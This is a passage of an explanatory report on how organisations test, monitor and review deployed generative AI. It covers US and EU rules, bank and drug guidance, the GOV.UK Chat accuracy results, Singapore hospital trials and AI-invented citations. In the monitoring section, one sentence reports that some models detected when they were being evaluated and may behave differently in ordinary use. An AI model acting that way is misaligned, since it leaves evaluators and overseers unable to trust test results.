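The Doctronic pilot also shows that being able to object to a system is different from having the authority to stop it. In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the recommendation letter, and officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and Doctronic's first results came out in May. A hospital that wants its clinical safety officer to be able to stop a system should grant that power in writing, because a right to object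 is much weaker.

### Gaps in monitoring after release

Once a system is in wide use, the hospital has to notice when its performance changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how well organisations can do this. The report, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

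The report divides monitoring into six kinds. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent. The others cover human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects on people. The portal's monthly sample mostly covers functionality. It would not show whether patients understand the replies, which falls under human factors.

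Participants and papers described difficulties with every kind. One is detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in what people ask of it. Nirujan and colleagues explain that drift is easy to miss because a model can get worse while ordinary technical measures, such as processor and memory use, remain normal. Another difficulty is keeping logs when several companies run parts of the system. To find out why the portal left out a warning, the hospital might need the search records from one company and the model's settings from another.

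People also change their behaviour in response to a system, and those feedback loops are hard to capture. Patients might learn that messages with the word "pain" get a quicker answer and start adding it to requests about parking, so the portal would flag more and more harmless messages. Rao and colleagues also report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Silent running partly addresses this because it uses real messages.

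Organisations also share too little information about incidents, so each may have to discover the same fault for itself. Experts have not agreed on how often to monitor or how much of the monitoring to automate. AI 800-4 collects experts' views and does not measure how many errors monitoring misses, so the hospital can use it as a list of weaknesses to look for, but not as a tested monitoring schedule.

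### When to test again

Some changes should trigger new tests whatever the monitoring shows.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | The full test set, a trial with planted errors, and silent running beside the old version |
| New instructions, documents or settings | The hospital adds a guideline on blood thinners | Tests of the part that changed, plus the sets for all severe hazards |
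| New group of users | The portal opens to Spanish speakers | The assessment, tests with new messages, and the rollout from its first stage |
| Incident | A patient receives another person's dose | Tests with the original message and close variants |
| New conditions for reviewers | The rota allows two minutes per draft instead of four | The trial with planted errors |

The last row is easy to forget because the software stays the same, but the reviewers are part of the system too.

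A model's answers can also change from one day to the next even though its name stays the same, as Suzuki found. The hospital could run the same 50 messages every night and investigate when more answers change than usual. It should also ask for a contract clause requiring the provider to give notice of changes to the model. If the provider withdraws the old version, the hospital's only safe fallback may be to answer messages by hand.

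Testers should compare the old and new versions message by message. Suppose a hospital's old version fails on 15 of 300 messages and the new one fails on 12. The old version may have handled six of those 12 correctly. If the new version omits an emergency warning in one of those six, the hospital should not install it yet, even though it fails on fewer messages overall.

### Returning live errors to the tests and the assessment

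Suppose a woman writes from her own account about her father's blood thinner. She takes the same drug at a higher dose, and the system drafts a reply with the dose from her record. The grader would have passed the draft, because the dose matches her current prescription. The clinician checks it against the same record and approves it, and nobody notices the error until a pharmacist phones.

Staff should first contact the family, pause replies about medicines and search past replies for phrases such as "my father". They then write an incident report. NIST suggests a minimum set of details for such reports, including the system, the date, what happened, who reported it and whom it affected.

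The testers run the original message several times to see whether the fault recurs, and write variants about a husband, a neighbour and a child. The developers can use some of the variants to correct the system, but the testers should hold others back for the next release decision. The testers should also keep messages from incidents separate from the random sample, because people notice some errors much more easily than others.

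The assessor adds a new hazard, a reply based on the wrong person's record, and rates its severity as 4. The search of past replies gives a first estimate of how often people write on someone else's behalf. The review screen might then display the question "Who is this message about?" before it shows the draft. NIST recommends an after-action review of the incident response once the immediate work is done. The hospital would want to know why a pharmacist found the error before its own staff did.

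Tools already exist for parts of this process, including some that automatically block an update if it fails a required test. But Nirujan and colleagues found that such tools rarely connect faults in live use with the system's history and the people accountable for it. In a hospital with one portal, one person can make that connection by hand, following each incident until the test set includes the new messages, the assessment includes the hazard, and whoever accepted the old residual risk has seen the new figure.

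## Laws and regulators that require testing, assessment or review

The hospital in the example chose its own tests, pass marks and rollout stages. Many deployers have less freedom, because a law or a regulator requires some of these steps. Which rules apply depends mostly on who the deployer is and what it uses the output for. Deployers must follow binding law but not guidance, which only sets out a regulator's views.

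### US federal agencies

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) dated April 3, 2025. It covers nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but not national security systems or private companies. It gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an agency's system would have to rely on another law.

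The main requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and treatment, decisions on public benefits, and federal hiring. An agency can decide that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, but an official has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. If the Department of Veterans Affairs ran the invented portal, replies about symptoms and medicines would probably be presumed high-impact, but replies about parking would not.

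An agency must follow seven practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible harms; have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment; get a signature from the person who accepts the risk |
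| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, looking for harm and for changes in the system or its use |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suitable for the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

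An agency that rents a model isn't exempt from testing it just because the provider keeps the code secret. OMB tells such agencies to query the service and study its answers, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. But it sets no minimum number of test cases and no pass mark. An agency could try 20 prompts, see no failures and record the test as done, even though a model with a 14% failure rate could produce the same result.

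A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

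OMB gave agencies 365 days to put the practices in place. From April 3, 2026, they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

The total number of AI uses was uncertain, but GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 of all kinds at 56 agencies. About 12% were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which would be roughly 430 uses. Generative AI was a small but fast-growing part of the total. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

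These counts depend on what each agency chooses to report. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency started including research projects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that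 nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

Some agencies instead changed which uses they labelled high-impact. The Department of Energy had given that label to two Microsoft products at one of its laboratories, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. In April it removed the label from both, so the seven practices no longer applied. This may well have been right, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the public can't easily tell from an inventory whether an agency has corrected a mistake or avoided the required practices. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses at all. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better,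 as reported in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but apparently did not need to, because it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses, updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the record of the app's safeguards. The department's immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews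 had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

The airport security agency made the update's one change in the other direction, raising a screening tool to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

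### When human review takes a use out of the rules

Most of these disputes are about whether the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies listed 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, and many said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

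OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM, the government's personnel office, nevertheless gives human review a large role in its August 27 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM says AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data behind it, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Under those conditions, an agency could have AI screen résumés, recommend whom to reject or rank candidates without following the seven practices. The memo is OPM's interpretation, not an official ruling by OMB.

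OPM's conditions require more than a promise to keep a human in the loop. The official must consult the applicant's documents as well as the AI's summary, and justify the decision from those documents. The use is high-impact if officials merely approve the AI's output, whatever the procedure is called, or if an official rejects an applicant with a written reason that only restates the AI's.

Critics think the guidance is still too permissive. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job. He calls the guidance a positive step overall because it gives agencies clear instructions. He also notes that high-impact status only adds safeguards and doesn't forbid a tool.

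The agency avoids the testing requirement by relying on its reviewers, but it needs a test to find out whether they catch errors. A hospital would have the same problem if it lowered the portal's risk tier because clinicians read every reply. A written justification is weak evidence, because an official misled by a summary can still cite real documents in support of the wrong conclusion. OPM asks for sampling to establish that the AI's output is accurate. It also tells agencies, in its model form, to reconsider if audits show that review isn't working, but it doesn't ask them to test the officials. An agency could do so by removing an applicant's qualification from some of the AI's summaries and counting how many officials notice it in the application.

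Review also depends on having enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. An agency that has left a use out of the high-impact class because officials review every case should classify the use again if it loses those officials.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally binds organisations that provide or use AI in the EU. Its most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

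The intended purpose decides the class, so the same language model can be high-risk in one office and not in the next.

| Generative use | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants from their CVs | High-risk | Recruitment is on the list |
| Assessing who qualifies for a public benefit | High-risk | Access to essential public services is on the list |
| Marking students' essays | High-risk | Evaluation of learning is on the list |
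| Researching the law for a judge | High-risk | The list includes legal research for courts |
| Researching the law for a law firm | Not high-risk | The firm does not act for the court |
| Drafting replies about appointment times | Not high-risk | Nothing on the list covers it |
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency | Possibly high-risk | The list includes triage of emergency patients, and the software may be a medical device |

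The last two rows matter for the portal because a hospital that added screening for emergency messages to make the system safer might also move it into the high-risk class. That would be a poor reason to leave the screening out, but the hospital should take legal advice before building it.

The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" test. A listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that copies CVs into a standard layout could qualify for this exception, but one that ranks the candidates could not, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people.

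Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

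Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

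Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. A deployer could use much of the ISO/IEC impact assessment for this purpose.

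Some organisations will have both sets of duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an organisation that develops a system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. A hospital that built a high-risk portal around a rented model would therefore probably have to meet both Article 14 and Article 26.

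### Published text in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. If a deployer publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, it must disclose that AI generated or altered the text. The deployer is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule also covers deployers outside the EU that intend their text for readers in the EU.

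Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. A reply to one patient is private correspondence, so the rule does not cover the portal's letters. It would cover a page about measles on the hospital's website, because public health is a matter of public interest. Other examples in the guidelines include a storm warning on social media and a listed company's report to investors. The rule does not cover an advertisement unless it makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

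The Commission's guidelines, published on July 20, 2026, also explain what counts as review. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. A spelling check, a cursory approval or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. Automated review doesn't count either. If a second AI system edits an article and a person then corrects only the grammar, the publisher has to label the article.

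The exception also lapses if AI changes the substance of the text after a person has approved it. Suppose a doctor approves the measles page, and the web team then uses an AI tool to shorten it, which removes the advice to phone before coming in. The hospital must now either label the page or have someone review the shorter text. To keep the exception, it could lock each page after approval or require a new review after every later AI edit.

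Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The guidelines advise putting the name and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility somewhere easy to find, such as a website's terms and conditions.

The article is binding, but the guidelines are not, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authorities. Deployers can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, and those that don't sign it may face more questions from the authorities.

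This is the most exact description of human review in any of these rules, but it applies where skipping review has the mildest consequences. The Act allows unreviewed articles if they are labelled, and for a publisher that puts out hundreds a day, labelling costs much less than paying people to check the facts. The exception also depends on what the reviewer does, so a review still qualifies if an expert checks every fact in good faith but misses a wrong dose.

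### Banks and drug makers

On April 17, 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on testing statistical models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice, such as validating a model before its first use and comparing its predictions with what later happens. It also recommends "effective challenge", a critical examination of the model by experts who have enough independence and standing to force a change.

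A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although a bank could apply much of the guidance to a system that drafts letters to customers. The federal guidance therefore covers how a US bank validates an ordinary credit-scoring model, but not a chatbot that discusses loans with customers. The regulators leave each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under its own risk management practices.

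The guidance does not cover generative AI, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if the bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. One of the three regulators, the OCC, has since addressed part of this omission with its framework for examiners, but that isn't binding either. The OCC supervises only some US banks, so a bank under the Federal Reserve can't assume that its own examiners will take the same approach.

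US drug manufacturing regulations that predate generative AI by decades make a company's quality control unit responsible for approving the specifications and procedures that affect its drugs. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this rule to AI. Purolea, a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan, had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that the company had broken the regulations by failing to check that these documents were accurate and met the legal requirements.

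Inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process, that is, without showing that the process reliably produced what it should. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter shows how the FDA interprets the existing rule, but because of these other problems, it does not show that the agency would send a warning over unreviewed AI documents alone. Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again with AI's help, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

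That kind of review might not have revealed the missing validation. A reviewer who doesn't know that the law requires validation could read every AI-written procedure carefully and find nothing wrong, just as a clinician who looks only at the draft can miss the absent emergency warning. The FDA therefore told the company to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production. Other deployers can list the legal requirements from the regulations before asking an AI system for a draft, then check the draft against that list.

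### Lawyers

Lawyers must check their work whether or not they use AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases certify that the legal arguments in each document they file have a proper basis, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". A court can penalise them if that was untrue. In 2025, the High Court in England similarly held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. Many filings have nevertheless contained invented citations, which shows that such a duty doesn't guarantee that anyone checks.

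The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how US lawyers' professional duties apply when they use generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and state authorities and courts set the binding rules. According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has AI summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the tool's summaries were accurate in an earlier test on a smaller set.

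This is unusual among the rules discussed here because it allows less review when a tool has done well in a test. That is sensible only if the test is large enough. If a lawyer checks 60 summaries and finds no errors, up to 4.9% of the tool's summaries could still be wrong, or about 49 in a set of 1,000 contracts. That might be acceptable in a first search for contracts with unusual terms, but not if one missed clause could decide the case. The contracts used in the test also have to resemble the new ones. For a court filing, the lawyer should look up every citation anyway, since each one takes only a few minutes and an invented case can lead to a penalty.

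### No required catch rate

The rules differ most in how they define adequate review.

| Rule | Legal force | Tests before system release | Standard for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Binds US federal agencies | Required for high-impact uses | Oversight "suitable" for the use |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Binding law from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider must test high-risk systems | Competent, trained people with authority and support |
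| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Binding law since August 2026, with non-binding guidelines | None | Examination of substance, including fact-checking |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance since April 2026 | Recommended, but not for generative AI | None for generative AI |
| US drug manufacturing rules | Binding law, older than generative AI | Company must validate its manufacturing process | Quality unit reviews and clears AI output |
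| Rule 11 | Binding court rule, older than generative AI | None | Inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" |

None of these laws or regulators sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires the deployer to measure it. The AI Act comes closest to setting numbers for the system itself, because providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against thresholds chosen in advance and state their accuracy in the instructions. It has no such requirement for testing the people who check the output. A deployer could therefore know that a system is wrong in 5% of cases, assign trained staff to review its output and comply with the law without knowing whether those staff catch 25% or 83% of the errors.

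There are good reasons not to write a single catch rate into law. A rate adequate for appointment letters would be far too low for prescriptions. Deployers could meet the target by planting errors that are easy to spot, such as misspelt names. A small trial gives an uncertain result even when the organisation runs it honestly.

Regulators could instead require deployers of high-risk systems to measure the catch rate for each severe hazard, and to record how they chose the planted errors and how much time reviewers had. OMB could ask for this in the impact assessment, which an independent reviewer already has to read. Until then, a deployer can run the trial voluntarily. The result would give an inspector or a court better evidence of "suitable" oversight than a policy stating that a person approves every output. But a recorded low catch rate would also show that the deployer knew its review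 was weak, so some lawyers may advise against measuring it.

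## What organisations have done in practice

Few organisations publish how they tested the generative AI systems they deploy, and fewer publish an error rate. Three public bodies have released at least some of this information.

| | GOV.UK Chat | Changi General Hospital | Singapore General Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Answers the public's questions about UK government services | Summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends a follow-up | Advises doctors who assess patients before surgery |
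| Main risks considered | Wrong answers, personal data, misuse | Wrong facts, advice that departs from guidelines | Wrong advice, departures from guidelines |
| Size of the tests | 1,084 answers marked by hand in one pilot, 1,338 reviewed in the next | About 100 past reports | 240 scenarios, then more than 270 patient assessments |
| Who checks an output | The user | Clinicians, though the hospital hoped to stop checking every case | The doctor who uses it |
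| Published result | 90% of answers accurate | None | Under 1% departed from guidelines |
| What changed | Search, filters, model and handling of unclear questions | The prompt now lists each fact separately | Doctors began to use it with real patients |

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of its chatbot in July 2023. The system answers questions using the site's guidance and links to the pages it used.

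Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included red-teaming by staff from across government. A dozen users tried the system in the fourth phase, and 1,000 invited users tried it in the fifth. GDS also carried out a data protection impact assessment and took pages with personal data out of the system.

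Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the chatbot useful. But experts who marked a sample of its answers found that they weren't accurate enough for a government site. A few contained confabulations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. If GDS had relied on the survey alone, it might have released the chatbot two years too early.

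The Government Digital Service (GDS) kept testing GOV.UK Chat. In 2024, it announced a pilot for people who use GOV.UK to run a business (Government Digital Service, 2024). *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the two public pilots GDS had run by March 2026. In the first, on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second, in the GOV.UK app, 641 users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

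The improvement came partly from newer models and partly from fixing faults GDS had found in its own tests. Some pages had been too long for the first system to process, so the team split them into sections that kept their headings. Some users had received no answer because their questions were unclear, so the chatbot now asks what they mean. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria that the team used to judge each change, including accuracy, completeness and reliability. Each change had to aim to improve at least one without making another worse. The team used AI models to grade the routine comparisons, and experts read samples of the conversations.

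GDS then released the chatbot to all users of the app on March 26, 2026, without publicity. Over the next seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well as in the pilot. The official launch followed on May 14. The staged rollout resembled the one the invented hospital planned, except that nobody approves the answers at any stage after release.

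### What 90% accuracy leaves out

If the 90% accuracy figure comes from the 1,338 answers that GDS reviewed in the app pilot, the 95% interval runs from 88.3% to 91.5%, so sampling error is a minor problem. The harm that the other 10% could do is harder to judge. GDS rates an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many answers fail because they cover only part of the question. If the chatbot answered 12,000 of the first 15,000 questions, about 1,200 answers fell short, though some will have been harmless. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) objects that a single figure doesn't show whether the faults are in trivial questions or in ones about tax, benefits and visas.

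LITRG, a group that explains tax to people on low incomes, tried the chatbot in May and soon found some important errors, which *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes. The chatbot correctly explained when someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, although it can. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked about a winter fuel payment, it answered "No, you do not need to give back" the money, and only later suggested checking total income against the £35,000 limit. LITRG's results suggested that less than 90% of the chatbot's tax answers were accurate, but the sample was small.

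*The Times* reported a similar omission, according to Bearing & Course Advisory. A user asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. That conclusion may have been right, because eligibility ends only above £100,000. But the answer didn't mention the limit, and a further £500 of savings interest would have taken the user over it.

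GDS already tests for completeness. It could report results separately for questions where a missing condition costs people money, and set a stricter limit for those questions. It could also keep any topic that failed out of the chatbot until it passed, as the hospital did with replies about medicines.

GDS leaves users to check each answer. The chatbot's official record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, names a director as the responsible owner and lists a data protection assessment and two security reviews, all completed in September 2025. Under "human review", it says that users can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged to check them. This is weak review, since many people ask the chatbot because they don't know the rule. Someone who has never heard of the childcare limit won't notice that it is missing unless they read the linked page, in which case the chatbot has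 saved them little time.

Users also bear the cost of a mistake. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. They are unlikely to succeed in blaming the chatbot, because users are repeatedly advised to check its answers.

Staff could not easily approve each answer before users see it. Even at two minutes each, 15,000 answers would take 500 hours, or about two full-time jobs for those seven weeks. The bigger problem is delay, because users now wait an average of 10.7 seconds and would instead have to wait for someone to be free. A refusal is quicker but leaves the user without an answer. The chatbot repeatedly declined to tell the Which? writer how to reduce inheritance tax. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to staff in the relevant department, which would suit these questions better than a guess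 or a refusal.

In the two pilots, GDS's filters blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply. If those attempts were independent, the zero-failure limit on the rate of successful attempts is 0.6%, but it applies only to attackers like those in the pilots. GDS also had the UK's AI Security Institute test the system. According to the official record, nobody can guarantee that every such attempt will fail.

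The minister responsible at the time told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's 90% figure can't support that claim without a comparable figure for people. A fair test would give helpline staff the same questions and let them ask about the caller's circumstances, as they normally would.

### Two hospitals in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired deployers with outside testers and set stricter conditions than most voluntary exercises. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or intended to go live, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The pilot covered only technical tests, so it shows little about how well human reviewers caught errors.

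Changi General Hospital entered a system that reads colonoscopy reports and recommends when the patient should have the next colonoscopy. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without someone verifying every summary. The main risks the hospital identified were wrong facts and recommendations that depart from US clinical guidelines. It also doubted that its existing automated score for summaries was reliable enough to replace human checks.

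In the test described by AI Verify Foundation (2025), experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 past reports, with patients' identities removed. The testing firm, SoftServe, compared these with the system's output on eight facts, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest. It also wrote the guidelines as a program of fixed rules that could work out the correct recommendation from the facts, so the testers didn't need a model to grade the output. The two teams spent about 30 hours on the tests.

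The most useful finding was that the system sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. Under the US guidelines, for example, a patient with six small adenomas (a common type of polyp) should return in three years, and so should a patient with one large adenoma. If a patient had a large adenoma and five others, a system that misread the size of the large one would still give the right date, and a test of only the final recommendation would miss the error. If the patient had only the large adenoma, the same error could postpone the next examination by several years.

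The exercise also exposed faults in the test, because the program lacked rules for some unusual cases. SoftServe concluded that 100 reports could not capture all the variation in the documents. Even if the system had made no mistakes, the true error rate could still have been 3%, or 30 patients in every 1,000. The case study therefore recommends keeping an expert involved and showing reviewers the words each fact came from. That is sound advice, but the hospital did not get the evidence it would need to stop checking. The error rates are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far short the system fell.

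Singapore General Hospital has published more about PEACH, a chatbot that helps doctors assess patients before surgery. In a first study with 240 clinical scenarios, fewer than 1% of its answers departed from guidelines, according to SingHealth's *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe*. That is at most two answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of departures extends to 3%.

The second study covered more than 270 real patient assessments in January and February 2025. Human reviewers confirmed that the chatbot's output was accurate, and doctors saved nearly six minutes of documentation per patient. The doctors also rated the chatbot 4.94 out of 5 for safety, but this is much weaker evidence than the reviewers' check. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 90% of physicians said they trusted AI drafts after missing most of the errors planted in them. A trial at Singapore General with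 planted errors would show whether its doctors notice when PEACH is wrong.

Public-facing systems in the pilot needed different tests. Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers went through automated red-teaming in six areas and conversations with simulated users (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). One lesson was that testers need realistic, varied questions from the setting where the system is used.

The pilot has since become a continuing programme, and Changi General Hospital has returned with a second system, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, and AI Verify Foundation had announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could help deployers choose a competent tester, but they still have to decide what to test and whether to publish the results.

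### Documents with invented sources

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report from the consulting firm Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found up to 20 errors in it, including a reference to a book that a law professor at the university had never written. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI, and agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 fee, the Associated Press reported in October 2025.

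Nobody looked up every source before the report left the firm. Doing so would almost certainly have caught the invented book and the quotation. Even 150 references, at five minutes each, would take less than 13 hours to check, and that time would cost little compared with the fee. The government department could also have checked a sample. If 10 of 150 references were invented, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

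The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. Even if the recommendations are sound, readers who can't trace them to real evidence have less reason to trust them. The colonoscopy system had a similar problem when it gave right answers based on wrong facts.

South Africa's government had a similar problem in 2026, when it withdrew its draft national AI policy amid concerns about inaccurate references that AI may have generated (Anand, 2026, *When AI gets it wrong*). Looking up the references before publication would probably have been enough to prevent this too. Anand, an executive at a technology services company, suggests AI-output detectors among other tools. Detectors would be a poor substitute because they don't check whether a source exists, and an invented reference is wrong whether a person or AI wrote it.

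Some failures happen even though several checks seem to be in place. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and included nonexistent court decisions in a filing. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a reply that they were. A second lawyer signed the filing without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

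The filing had therefore been through an automated check and a second lawyer, but neither check was independent. ChatGPT was used to check its own output, and the second lawyer relied on the first. A search in a legal database would have exposed the invented cases in minutes, but someone would have had to read the decisions to find a real case that the filing described wrongly.

### A policy written as steps

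The State of Iowa's AI policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025, is more specific than the instructions many organisations give staff to use AI responsibly or check its output. Bureau of AI's *Generative AI Governance* summarises the policy's rules and suggests how an organisation could build them into its ordinary work.

| Iowa's rule | How to put it into practice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
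| No freely available AI tools without written approval | Block unapproved tools on the network; require a form that states the purpose and the data | An approved tool can still be inaccurate |
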